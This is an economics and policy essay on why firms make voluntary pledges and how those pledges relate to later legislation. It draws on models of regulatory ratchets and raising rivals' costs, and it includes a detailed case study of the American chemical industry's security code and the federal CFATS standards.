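In the model so far, one firm's pledge sets the law. In an industry with many firms, lawmakers might instead require something like the average pledge. With ten equal firms, one that raises its pledge by 1 raises the law by only 0.1, so it has little reason to hold back. If there are *n* such firms and each decides alone, each will pledge 5/(1 + *pT*/*n*). With an even chance of a law lasting four periods, each firm's pledge is 2.5 when there are two firms and about 4.2 when there are ten.

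All ten firms would be better off if they all held back, because a more generous pledge by any one firm slightly raises the legal minimum for the other nine. A trade association can solve this free-rider problem by writing one code for everyone. It takes the full effect on the law into account, so it chooses about 1.7, as a single firm would.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett advise competition authorities to let industries coordinate on pollution pledges. This advice therefore looks less attractive if lawmakers are likely to pass a law anyway and set its requirements at the level in the industry's code.

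Lawmakers may also follow the best firm instead of the average. Japan's Top Runner programme, which covers appliances and other goods that use energy, gives producers until a target year to match the most efficient product on the market. Under such a rule, the leader's pledge alone determines the legal minimum, so the leader has the strongest reason to hold back. But it can lower the minimum only to the next-best firm's pledge. If its nearest rival has pledged 3, a leader that would like to pledge 1.7 should also pledge 3, because going lower would hurt its reputation without changing the law.

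The ratchet effect should therefore be easiest to find where one association writes the industry's code, as with Australia's banks, or where a single firm is well ahead of the rest. A small company in a crowded industry can promise what it likes, since lawmakers are unlikely to base a law on its pledge.

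## The view that firms write pledges as a first draft of the law they want

A firm may also welcome its pledge becoming law. If it expects lawmakers to act soon and to borrow existing text because they are short of time and expertise, it gains by writing first, because whoever writes that text chooses what to measure, which companies to cover and what counts as compliance. Like the fear of setting a legal minimum, this reasoning assumes the firm believes its pledge will shape the law, but here the firm may want to promise more.

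Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Influencing future regulations*, write that once a legislature has passed a law, companies can no longer use voluntary environmental action to prevent it, but they can still use it to influence the detailed rules that carry the law out. In an article in *Regulation*, Lyon calls this kind of influence subtler than campaign contributions or hired lobbyists, because the company actually changes its environmental performance.

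### Whether lawmakers borrow text

The best evidence comes from American state legislatures. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and mostly Republican state legislators together to draft model bills. For example, companies that sell online schooling drafted ALEC bills that would require pupils to take online courses to graduate. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, combined leaked ALEC documents with a survey of legislators, both from 1995. States were more likely to enact ALEC's bills if their legislators spent less time on legislation and had fewer resources for it. States under conservative control were also more likely to enact them.

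States copy from each other too. Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, compared nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They scored each new law from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest earlier one. They estimate that a law from California, whose legislature has the most resources, would score about 21 points lower than one from New Hampshire, whose legislature has the fewest. They suspect that money for staff explains the difference, but their results on this are inconclusive.

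Legislators often copy model bills. *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity found at least 10,000 bills in eight years that reproduced model text almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of them became law. One Pennsylvania legislator who had put his name to 72 copied bills told the reporters he had not known where they came from.

However, a model bill is already in legal form, and its authors usually lobby for it. Someone has to turn a pledge into legal language first, and none of these studies counted how often lawmakers do that. The studies support the claim that busy lawmakers borrow text, but not that a company can expect them to borrow its pledge.

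### Why a firm would want a rule that it must obey

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies lack the government's power to compel people, so they have a reason to seek its use.

Stigler asked why an industry would seek rules when it could ask for money. His example was the US limit on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry, but refiners would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered the business. Established firms therefore prefer rules that restrict entry. Voters tolerate such rules because each voter loses only a little, and finding out about the loss takes more effort than it is worth.

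He also showed how much can depend on the drafting. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Trucks that ran between stations competed with the railways, so setting a lower limit for them protected the railways through a rule that was nominally about weight.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a dominant firm can profit from a burden it shares with its competitors. A firm that cuts prices to ruin a rival loses money at first and may never recover it. Raising the rival's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives, because a rival with higher costs produces less and the dominant firm can then raise its price or sell more. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does.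 Salop and Scheffman mention that mandatory product standards may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

Suppose a law requires a safety test that costs every firm $10 million a year, however much it sells, and that the market price then rises by $2.

| | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold each year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Cost of the test per unit | $1 | $10 |
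| Price rise per unit | $2 | $2 |
| Change in yearly profit, if sales stay the same | +$10 million | −$8 million |

Any firm that sells more than 5 million units makes a net gain. An incumbent that already runs the test gains the full $20 million, because the law adds nothing to its costs. A firm that wants its pledge to become law therefore spends the least by pledging what it already does.

However, the price rises only if the test drives some small firms out or discourages new ones from entering. The traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output, as Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, but the test is a fixed cost. It doesn't make an extra unit more expensive to produce, so the firms that remain in the market have no direct reason to charge more. An incumbent that wasn't already running the test is therefore counting on some rivals being too small to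 afford it. If every firm stays and the price doesn't change, the incumbent has wasted $10 million a year.

### Firms that try to raise the standard

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, combined this incentive with the ratchet effect. In his model, a regulator announces a pollution standard and firms do research to make it cheaper to meet. The regulator then revises the standard in light of the results, before the firms compete for customers. Successful research leads to a tougher standard, which costs the innovator money but may cost its rivals more.

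In Puller's numerical example, a firm with no competitors has no rival to burden and does no research, and society gets 83% of the possible benefit from regulation. If the regulator could bind itself to its first standard, society would get 98%. With two equal firms, society gets 99% even if the regulator can't bind itself. If one firm held back, it would risk its competitor doing the research, which would lead to a tougher standard and leave the firm that held back with higher costs.

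The result depends on how easily rivals can copy each other's discoveries. If each firm can use 80% of what the other discovers, neither does any research. The result also depends on how much higher the weaker firm's costs are. If they are only somewhat higher, the leader gains little by innovating more, because the regulator prefers to relax the standard and keep the market competitive. If they are much higher, the leader may innovate enough to lead the regulator to set a standard that drives the weaker firm out. Puller warns that his results are sensitive to his assumptions, so the percentages are only illustrations.

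In the earlier worked example, a firm's best pledge was 5 with no law in prospect and 5/(1 + *pT*) with a chance *p* of a law lasting *T* periods. Suppose that each unit of legal stringency also brings the firm a gain of *b* per period because the law hurts its rivals. The best pledge is then (5 + *pTb*)/(1 + *pT*). With an even chance of a law lasting four periods, the best pledge is about 1.7 if *b* is 0, 5 if *b* is 5, and 7 if *b* is 8. If the law would hurt rivals enough, the firm should promise more than it would if no law were possible.

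In the model by Lutz and colleagues, the leading firm wants a weaker minimum standard because its customers pay for quality. In Puller's model, customers don't care about the improvement the standard requires, so a strict standard affects only costs. One would therefore expect firms to make demanding pledges about things their customers don't pay for, such as factory emissions, and more cautious ones about qualities that help sell their products.

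Puller's examples suggest that some firms seek strict rules. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. A vice-president of its competitor Maytag complained that Whirlpool saw regulation as a competitive weapon. In June 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California's air regulator research on how to make cleaner petrol cheaply. That November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with a patent Unocal had applied for but not disclosed. Courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent. The FTC alleged that Unocal officials had discussed internally how to use the research to bring about such standards. If they did, this is unusually direct evidence that a company planned to get a rule that favoured it.

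Pesticide regulation provides more systematic evidence. Perlman (2019), in *For Safety or Profit?*, describes how the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA in 2002 for failing to ban a pesticide whose patent it had once held. Banning an old product removes the generic versions and leaves more room for the company's newer, patented ones. Perlman studied American limits on pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015. Princeton SPIA (2019), her university's public-affairs school, reports that companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes in the limits, even after she accounted for the pesticides' main safety characteristics. Companies also lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products.

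None of these companies needed a voluntary pledge, because they could go directly to the regulator. A pledge might still help, since a company that already follows the rule it wants can show that the rule is practical. But the cases are better evidence that firms seek rules that help them than that they use pledges to get those rules.

### How to recognise a tilted pledge

A firm that wrote a pledge to gain an advantage from the resulting law would probably choose a measure on which it already does well. For example, a food company designing a nutrition label could choose the serving size that makes its products look healthiest.

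If firms want their pledges to become law in order to burden small rivals, complying should also involve large fixed costs, which small firms find harder to bear. An exemption for small firms is evidence against this motive. Australia's mandatory grocery code and the framework requirement in California's SB 53 apply only to large companies, so neither puts these costs on a small newcomer.

Another sign is a requirement to follow a procedure or install certain equipment, when requiring a result would have let rivals find a cheaper method. *Regulation* recounts how eastern American producers of high-sulfur coal joined environmentalists in the 1970s to support a rule requiring scrubbers on every new coal-fired unit, whatever coal it burned. Scrubbers remove sulfur from a power station's exhaust. Under a simple emissions limit, some power companies could presumably have complied by buying low-sulfur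 coal from the West. The scrubber rule undermined that coal's cost advantage.

The firm may also want one national rule to replace stricter local ones. American industry groups have used model bills this way at state level, to overturn city bans on plastic bags and city minimum wage increases. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Airbnb supported the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank that promoted bills in four states to strike down local limits on short-term rentals. A pledge cannot override a local law, so this aim is more likely to appear in a company's lobbying, such as an AI developer's support for one bill over another.

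Each of these features can have an innocent explanation. Companies measure what they have data on, and a thorough test may cost the same for a small firm as for a large one. When results are hard to observe, inspectors can check only procedures. Small firms may also want a single national rule, because they can't afford lawyers in every state. Stronger evidence would be a record of the firms rejecting an alternative that protected the public equally well and cost their rivals less.

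### Objections

Firms in the same industry often want different laws. When the United States considered stricter fuel-economy standards in the 1980s, Chrysler supported them because it had dropped many of its large cars, while General Motors and Ford generally opposed them. Members of an industry association can refuse to sign a code that would hurt them. This view therefore fits a pledge by one leading company better than a code for a whole industry, unless large firms control the association or the burden falls on companies outside it.

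Lawmakers also change the voluntary plans they turn into law. When the government set compulsory oil import quotas in 1959, it let the smallest refiners import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. It also limited the largest refiners to about three-quarters of the quotas they had under an earlier voluntary plan. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market. A company that dominates its industry may therefore have less influence over a future law than it expects.

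Most borrowed text never becomes law. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, estimate that between 1995 and 2013 state legislators introduced 10,370 bills derived from one business group's proposals and enacted 1,573, or about 15%. A small amendment can also remove the advantage of the firm that wrote the text. If lawmakers exempted every firm with sales below 5 million units from the $10 million test, only the incumbent would have to pay for it, not the newcomer.

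A law that favours incumbents may also be good for the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises examples of this from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

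In the worked example, a $2 price rise on 11 million units costs buyers $22 million a year. If the test prevents $50 million worth of injuries to buyers, they are still better off, even if the incumbent proposed it only to hurt its rival. But a cheaper test might have prevented the same injuries without driving any firm out of the market, and lawmakers who worked only from the incumbent's draft might never have heard of it.

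## The view that pledges are written for other audiences, and where the four views disagree

Companies make pledges for many reasons unrelated to legislation. Customers want safe products, staff want an employer they aren't ashamed of, and insurers want to know what they are covering. Someone who writes a pledge for these audiences may not consider whether lawmakers will read it.

### Campaigners who go straight to the company

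In the summer of 2000, before the Sydney Olympics, Greenpeace began a boycott of Coca-Cola over HFCs, refrigerant gases in its drinks machines that Greenpeace said contributed to global warming. Greenpeace published a poster of Coca-Cola's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines, rather than lobbying governments to ban HFCs from them. Coca-Cola promised to stop using HFCs in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics. Baron (2003), in *Going Head to Head*, calls this private politics, in which activists try to force a company to change "without relying on law-making or law enforcement".

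Campaigners often turn to companies because they expect little from legislatures. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (2014) quotes one who found companies "more responsive to public opinion than certain legislatures". If campaigners approach a company because a law is unlikely, the company has little reason to worry about one when it responds.

Few companies ever face a boycott, but Baron warns that this doesn't mean boycotts matter little, because many firms adopt policies early to avoid becoming targets. Similarly, American presidents veto few bills, partly because Congress writes bills with the veto in mind. He thinks companies are most exposed if they sell to consumers who can easily switch brands. The oil company BP promised to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 10% after its chief executive spoke publicly about climate policy in 1997. An assistant to the chief executive explained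 that petrol costs nearly the same everywhere, so a company with a poor record might lose customers.

BP's critics then used its promises against it. A Greenpeace campaigner said in 2001 that the company's green brand had motivated activists to make it keep its "implicit promises". In November 2002, BP left a group that was lobbying to open an Arctic wildlife refuge to drilling. This resembles the ratchet effect, with campaigners in place of lawmakers. A firm that promises little may therefore fear its critics rather than a future legal minimum.

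### A reputation that competitors share

Private politics explains why one company makes a pledge, but not why a whole industry writes a code. King, Lenox and Barnett proposed in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". If outsiders can't tell careful firms from careless ones, one firm's accident hurts the reputation of them all, much as one farmer's extra cattle can ruin a shared pasture. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the founding chairman of the American nuclear operators' safety institute said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

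Barnett and King (2008) tested the idea on the American chemical industry in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Insurers became wary of anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. The industry responded with its Responsible Care programme, which began with outreach to people living near its plants. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the fears he once had.

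The researchers studied 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 and the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company reduced the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible once Responsible Care was running. By then, accidents at member companies did less harm to the rest of the industry, and non-members benefited as much as members.

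These results are good evidence that chemical companies shared a reputation, but weaker evidence that the companies weren't thinking about the law. One reason to protect a shared reputation is that a bad one leads to new laws. Share prices also reflect everything investors expect to affect profits, including the cost of new regulation, as Barnett and King acknowledge. Investors may have sold a company's shares after a competitor's accident because they expected stricter rules, and stopped when Responsible Care made such rules look less likely.

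### Becoming law by accident

If firms write pledges for other audiences, the pledges that become law do so by accident. For example, after a scandal, legislators want to act quickly, and their staff look for text to borrow. They find a pledge that a company wrote years earlier to reassure its customers. The company may well oppose turning it into law.

Even a firm that knew such accidents happen might sensibly ignore them. In the earlier worked example, a 1% chance of a law lasting ten periods lowers the best pledge only from 5 to about 4.5, but a 10% chance halves it. The argument therefore holds only if firms think codification is very unlikely when they draft their pledges, or don't think about it at all.

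The Sullivan Principles, a code for American companies in South Africa under apartheid, may be an example. Leon Sullivan, an American minister, launched the code in 1977, and signatories promised integrated workplaces and equal pay for equal work. Seidman (2003) argues in *Monitoring Multinationals* that companies would not have agreed without organised pressure from social movements. Churches raised the matter as shareholders, and students campaigned against their universities' investments. In 1970 two Polaroid employees discovered that the company supplied film for the passes that black South Africans had to carry, and their campaign among co-workers forced it to stop selling there. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed a compulsory code, and its paper *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (1984) also describes the code's original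 purpose as partly to "mute criticism".

By the mid-1980s members of Congress were proposing to make the code compulsory. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass a sanctions law, which included employment principles much like Sullivan's. The companies that signed the code in 1977 could have guessed that some law was possible, since a congressman had held hearings in the early 1970s on American business in South Africa. They would have needed much more foresight to expect their own code to become part of that law.

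### Writing for several audiences at once

The same code also shows the main weakness of this view, which is that a company could satisfy both Congress and its shareholders with one signature. The Los Angeles Times' *More U.S. Firms Join Opposition to Apartheid* reports that 20 to 25 more companies signed between October 1984 and the following March, compared with nine in the previous year. D. Reid Weedon, whose consulting firm monitored the code, thought a number of companies were responding to the bills in Congress. He also said many were "feeling the heat from their shareholders" and would rather sign than have the subject dominate their annual meetings.

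Reid and Toffel (2009), in *Responding to public and private politics*, found the same mixture in companies' disclosure of their climate strategies. Companies were more likely to disclose if shareholders had filed resolutions against them or others in their industry. They were also more likely to disclose if American states were threatening to regulate their industry, or even a different one.

Companies may still respond differently to different audiences. In *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, Hiatt, Grandy and Lee (2015) studied American oil and gas companies from 1982 to 2010, when activists were seeking a federal climate law that never passed. They measured the legal threat by counting activists who testified at congressional hearings on climate change, and private politics by counting protests against each company. They looked at three responses: injecting carbon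 dioxide underground to extract more oil, joining associations concerned with climate change, and issuing press releases on the subject.

| A sizeable increase (one standard deviation) in | Use of carbon dioxide injection over other techniques | Joining another climate association | Issuing a press release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activists testifying in Congress | 75% more likely | No effect | No effect |
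| Protests against the company | No increase | 3% more likely | 5% more likely |

Carbon dioxide injection was less profitable than the alternatives, so it is harder to explain as ordinary business. The companies seem to have changed their operations with lawmakers in mind and their public statements with protesters in mind. Since pledges are public statements, this gives some support to the view that they are written for other audiences. But the effects on statements were small, and many of the press releases weren't pledges. In one, Exxon's chairman argued that developing countries needed to use more fossil fuels. Hiatt and colleagues also found that each kind of pressure weakened companies' response to the other, so a company busy with protesters may pay less attention to Congress.

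Another reason to doubt that firms ignore the law is that a large company's lawyers presumably read an important pledge before it comes out, whoever it is for, and know that a court or the FTC may enforce it. They might delete a promise about "all" products or add "where feasible". In doing so they anticipate enforcement under existing law, which should affect pledges about equally whether or not a new bill is under discussion. Cautious wording therefore doesn't show that a firm expected new legislation, though a change in wording soon after someone introduces a bill is better evidence.

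### What each view predicts

The table compares the four views at three stages. A law is remote if nobody with power is proposing one. It is possible but avoidable if lawmakers might still drop it, and certain if they will pass it, though they may not yet have settled the text.

| Why firms pledge, or hold back | Law remote | Law possible but avoidable | Law certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| To prevent a law | Few pledges, with weak promises and no need for clear wording | Many pledges, strong enough to satisfy the law's supporters and concrete enough to convince them | Few new pledges, unless they might delay the law |
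| To avoid setting a high legal minimum | As many and as strong as the gain in reputation is worth, in ordinary wording | Fewer and weaker pledges, worded narrowly, or vaguely if firms expect a lenient reading | Fewest and weakest if lawmakers will copy the pledges, with equally cautious wording; back to normal if they have already set the level |
| To write a first draft of the law | As many and as strong as the gain in reputation is worth, in ordinary wording | More pledges, strong where compliance would cost rivals most, in precise wording | Most pledges just before lawmakers settle the text, in wording that they could copy |
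| To satisfy other audiences | Number and strength depend on campaigns, accidents and customers; wording suits the audience | No change because of the law | No change because of the law |

The last row is hard to test because a scandal can prompt both protests and legislation, so pledges may multiply as a law approaches even if firms care only about the protesters. One way to separate the two explanations is to compare companies that face the same bill but different audiences. Baron notes that a company selling machine tools to other businesses is less vulnerable to a boycott than one selling soft drinks. If both pledged equally when the same bill threatened them, pressure from customers would probably not explain the pledges, though pressure from insurers or staff still might.

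### Where the views disagree

The views differ on whether firms expected a law and, if so, whether they expected lawmakers to use their pledges. A firm trying to prevent a law must expect one, but it needn't think that lawmakers would use its pledge. A firm that holds back in its pledge, or uses it to draft the law it wants, must expect both. Minutes in which a code's drafters discussed a coming bill without ever considering that it might borrow their wording would weaken the holding-back and drafting views. Evidence that the drafters rewrote a promise because of the bill would weaken the other-audiences view. The prevention view would be weaker if firms pledged just as much where nobody was threatening to legislate.

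The four views also disagree about whether firms promise less as binding law gets closer. A decline in pledges isn't enough to show that firms fear their pledges will set a high legal minimum, because firms that pledged in order to prevent a law would also stop once they had failed. If firms do fear setting a high minimum, their pledges should also recover when lawmakers base the minimum on something else. If firms strengthened a pledge while lawmakers were proposing to copy it, that would be evidence against this view.

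The companies in South Africa did roughly that. The Heritage Foundation was warning about a compulsory code in September 1984. That December, according to the Multinational Monitor, the signatories unanimously adopted a tougher version, which a group of companies had helped to draft. It committed them to lobby the South African government against apartheid. But campaigners were pressing American companies to leave the country. A company that wanted to stay might have preferred even a strict, compulsory code to leaving, so the case may be weak evidence about firms that face no such threat.

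A firm that wants lawmakers to copy its pledge should make the wording more precise as a law gets closer. Looser wording would count against that motive. Tighter wording would count against the idea that firms hide behind vague promises, but not against the idea that they hold back. If firms write for other audiences, the wording should change only when the audience does. For example, an insurer may want a detailed testing procedure, while a shopper may be happy with a sentence on the packet.

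Finally, the views disagree about whether the resulting law favours the firms that wrote the pledge. It should regularly favour them if they wrote the pledge to shape the law for their own benefit, and only sometimes if lawmakers happened to adopt their text. Hiatt and colleagues recount that German carmakers had invested heavily in catalytic converters before policymakers chose them over rival clean-engine technologies as the emission standard. That outcome suited the carmakers, but they could have made the same investment for other reasons. Cases where the law went against the firms would be more informative. If firms often lobbied against laws based on their own pledges, or if those laws usually cost them more than their rivals, it would be hard to maintain that they had written the pledges as first drafts of law.

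## Did firms foresee the law? The chemical industry

The chemical industry has made two large pledges that we can compare with later events. Responsible Care, its general safety and environmental programme, took shape after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984. In 2002 the American industry added a security code, and a federal law on the same subject followed in 2007. That law lapsed in 2023, so we can compare the industry's promises before, during and after the law.

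### How Responsible Care began

According to von Knebel's case study, *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, the guiding principles of Responsible Care came from a study of twelve industry leaders that Canada's government had commissioned. After Bhopal, the Canadian chemical association made the programme compulsory for its members, who had to review their safety practices and publish the findings. The American association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988.

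The founders talked mostly about public opinion. The share of people with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30% to 14%. Dow Canada found an example of the shared-reputation problem: people within six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people further away judged it by the industry as a whole. Pierre Choquette, who ran a Canadian company's plastics division, called the programme "absolutely essential to the survival of our industry". The American association tested its 1990 publicity campaign with polls and focus groups, and stressed a "commitment to improve performance" because that message tested best.

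Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, reports that the American association said it started the programme partly to avoid costly government intervention. This supports the view that firms pledge to prevent a law, but it doesn't show that anyone expected lawmakers to borrow the programme's wording. Jennifer Nash, who compared American trade associations' environmental codes, found them only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. In such industries, it is hard to tell whether firms were responding to fear of the public or fear of the legislature.

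The American codes covered six subjects: community awareness and emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the care of products after sale. They specified management practices but let companies decide how to meet each requirement. Companies assessed themselves every year and reported to the association, which encouraged them to "go at their own pace". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but without outside checks it had little way of knowing which companies did.

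### Whether members improved more than other firms

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed about 3,600 American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. The industry as a whole became cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because some firms will join for the reputation and do little.

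Firms chose whether to join the programme, and those with the worst pollution problems may have had the most reason to. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that affected whether a company joined but should not have affected pollution at its plants. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, weighting pollution by toxicity. They estimate that membership raised pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

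The programme seems to have worked better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. This pattern makes sense if companies cared most about avoiding another Bhopal. An explosion makes the news and hurts every firm in the industry, while a slightly higher emissions figure does not. So a pledge can be weak on one subject and strong on another, even when the same companies wrote it for the same reasons.

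When Lenox repeated his criticism in 2002, the association's representative, Yosie, replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that there was now "a new mandatory security program with third-party verification" (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The association was already using the security code to defend its reputation on pollution.

### Whether the association expected a law in 2002

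Chemical companies had begun writing security guidelines before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their trade association, the American Chemistry Council, published them that October. In January 2002 the council's board ordered a compulsory code, and it adopted the code in June. The council's *Implementation Guide for Responsible Care® Security Code of Management Practices* (2002) sets out 13 practices and a timetable. Companies had to assess their most dangerous sites by the end of 2002 and finish improving them by the end of 2003. Every practice had to be in place by June 2005.

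The association almost certainly knew that a law was possible. Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a chemical security bill at the end of October 2001, months before the code. A Senate committee approved the bill unanimously in July 2002, but industry groups lobbied against it and the full Senate never voted on it. By October 2002 the heads of the Office of Homeland Security and the Environmental Protection Agency had written to the *Washington Post* about chemical security. *Legislative Approaches to Chemical Facility Security* (Shea, 2006) cites their letter as an example of the calls for federal legislation.

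The threat of a law may have made the code stricter or brought it about sooner, but companies also had their own reasons to guard their plants. A 2005 *Washington Post* editorial noted their "financial and practical interests in not having their chemical plants blown up".

There is much less evidence that the drafters expected the code itself to become law. The guide tells companies to watch for new security regulations, particularly from the states, and warns that following the code does not guarantee legal compliance. It also states that its sample strategies are "in no way intended to establish a standard, legal obligation, or preferred option". This wording seems intended to keep a court from using the guide against a company after an attack. But the disclaimer covers only the sample strategies, not the 13 practices, which are compulsory for members.

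The code was specific about procedure but vague about results. Companies had to meet fixed deadlines and use one of a few accepted assessment methods, but they only had to adopt security measures "commensurate with risks", and they judged the risks themselves. The association may have drafted the code this way because it feared writing its own legal minimum, or because the code had to cover about 2,000 very different sites. But the strict deadlines are hard to explain if the drafters were mainly trying to promise little.

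### Why the association came to support a law

Parts of the code soon gained legal force. Congress passed a port security law in late 2002, with the association's support, and the Coast Guard accepted the code as an alternative way for chemical plants to comply. Baltimore's security ordinance also accepted the code as an alternative. Maryland passed a law in 2004 that, in the association's words, mirrored the code. After this, the association had good reason to expect that a federal law would draw on the code too.

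In July 2005, Martin Durbin asked a Senate committee for such a law on the association's behalf (*Chemical Facility Security*, 2005). He wanted national standards that let each site choose its own security measures, and he wanted sites to assess their vulnerabilities using methods like those the code accepted. He also wanted the Department of Homeland Security to be able to credit members for the work they had already done under the code, which had cost more than $2 billion. The association had supported the laws that Maryland and New York passed, but it feared "a patchwork of potentially conflicting state efforts".

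Durbin was equally clear that the law should leave out "inherent safety", which means designing a process so that less can go wrong, for instance by using a less toxic chemical or storing less of it. Environmental groups wanted a law to require companies at least to consider such changes. Durbin argued that replacing one hazard can create another, and that officials should not second-guess engineers on the subject. Yet under the code, members were already supposed to take "inherently safer approaches" into account. The association was willing to make the promise but didn't want a regulator to judge whether members had kept it.

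Shea reports that in November 2005 New Jersey made previously voluntary security practices mandatory for chemical plants and required certain plants to review their existing processes for safer alternatives.

The association's testimony fits the view that firms use pledges to draft the law they want, but it came three years after the code. Members had already paid for the code by then, so asking Congress to build on it made sense whatever the drafters had intended in 2002. The industry was also divided. In June 2005 a witness for two oil industry associations told a House committee that voluntary efforts proved industry "does not need to be prodded by government mandates".

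### What the federal standards kept and changed

Congress authorised federal rules in October 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007. The table compares them with the 2002 code.

| | Security code, 2002 | Federal standards, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Members of the association | Any site the department judged high-risk, with some exemptions; about 3,200 in 2023 |
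| Risk tiers | Four; companies ranked their own sites | Four; the department ranked the sites |
| Vulnerability assessment | Full for the top three tiers, simpler for the fourth | Compulsory, and submitted to the department |
| Site plan | Companies chose and documented measures to match the risk | Plan had to meet 18 performance standards and win the department's approval |
| Outside verification | Firefighters, police, insurers or officials confirmed that the company had installed what it planned; none for the fourth tier | Federal inspectors checked the site against its approved plan |
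| Checks on staff | No access to the terrorist watchlist | Watchlist checks, run by the department from 2015 |

The biggest change was in who judged whether security was good enough. In *Homeland Security*, Stephenson (2005) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the code's outside verifiers didn't have to check whether a company had assessed its weaknesses properly or chosen adequate measures. A company could pass if it built a fence as planned, even if the fence was inadequate. Under the federal standards, the department could reject such a plan.

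The law was narrower than the code in two respects. It concentrated on individual sites, whereas the code also covered suppliers, transport and customers. Congress also barred the department from rejecting a plan for lacking any particular security measure, so the department could require a plant to address a risk but not to do so by switching to a safer chemical. This gave the association what it wanted on inherent safety.

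The department did not necessarily copy the code, because the two texts had common sources. Sandia, a government laboratory, had developed one of the code's approved assessment methods, and the 2002 port law already required assessments and security plans. Chemical Processing's *CFATS E-News* (2011), by a security company's director, does say that the department looked at the code when it worked with Congress on the law. The Coast Guard's recognition is firmer evidence of the code's influence, since the agency named the code and accepted it.

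### Did members want to bind everyone else?

A company that has already paid for better security may want a law that makes other companies pay too. Durbin told senators that about 20% of high-risk sites had not taken steps comparable to his members', and that the country would not be safe until every site that needed protection had taken such steps. He also quoted an outside expert who said members deserved "a level playing field". By then nearly all members had finished their improvements and had them verified, so a law with similar requirements would have cost them relatively little.

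Members certainly wanted non-members covered, but it is less clear whether they wanted to raise rivals' costs. About 15,000 American sites held large quantities of the most dangerous chemicals, but only about 4,000 of them manufactured the chemicals. The others included waterworks, fertiliser suppliers and food warehouses, which don't compete with chemical companies. The association's members already made about 90% of the country's basic industrial chemicals, so they had few outside rivals in that part of the business.

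The association also asked for flexible standards based on each site's risk. A company that wanted to hurt small competitors would gain more from a rule that made every site install an expensive measure. Some smaller firms had also accepted the same burden voluntarily. Stephenson reports that the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represents small and medium-sized sites, required its members to follow the code.

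Members also had reason to care about security at nonmembers' plants. An attack on a badly guarded plant would frighten the public about all chemical plants, and Congress might respond with a harsher law than the one Durbin requested. The code could not prevent this because it covered only about 1,100 of the 15,000 sites. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security told the GAO that voluntary efforts would not be enough and that all 15,000 sites should have to assess and reduce their vulnerabilities. By 2005 the association could no longer expect to prevent a law by improving its own members' security, and its best remaining choice was to influence what the law required.

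### After the law lapsed

Congress had to renew the programme periodically. In July 2023 the House of Representatives passed an extension, but an objection in the Senate blocked a motion to consider it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* explains. From 28 July the department could no longer inspect sites or make them follow their security plans.

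The law was still not back in force by September 2026, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. The responsible agency now offers voluntary help, but its chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year, and it has stopped most site assessments. The GAO recommended that the agency find a way for companies to check staff against the terrorist watchlist voluntarily. The department disagreed, partly because it no longer had the legal framework for its earlier checks. Those checks had covered about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list.

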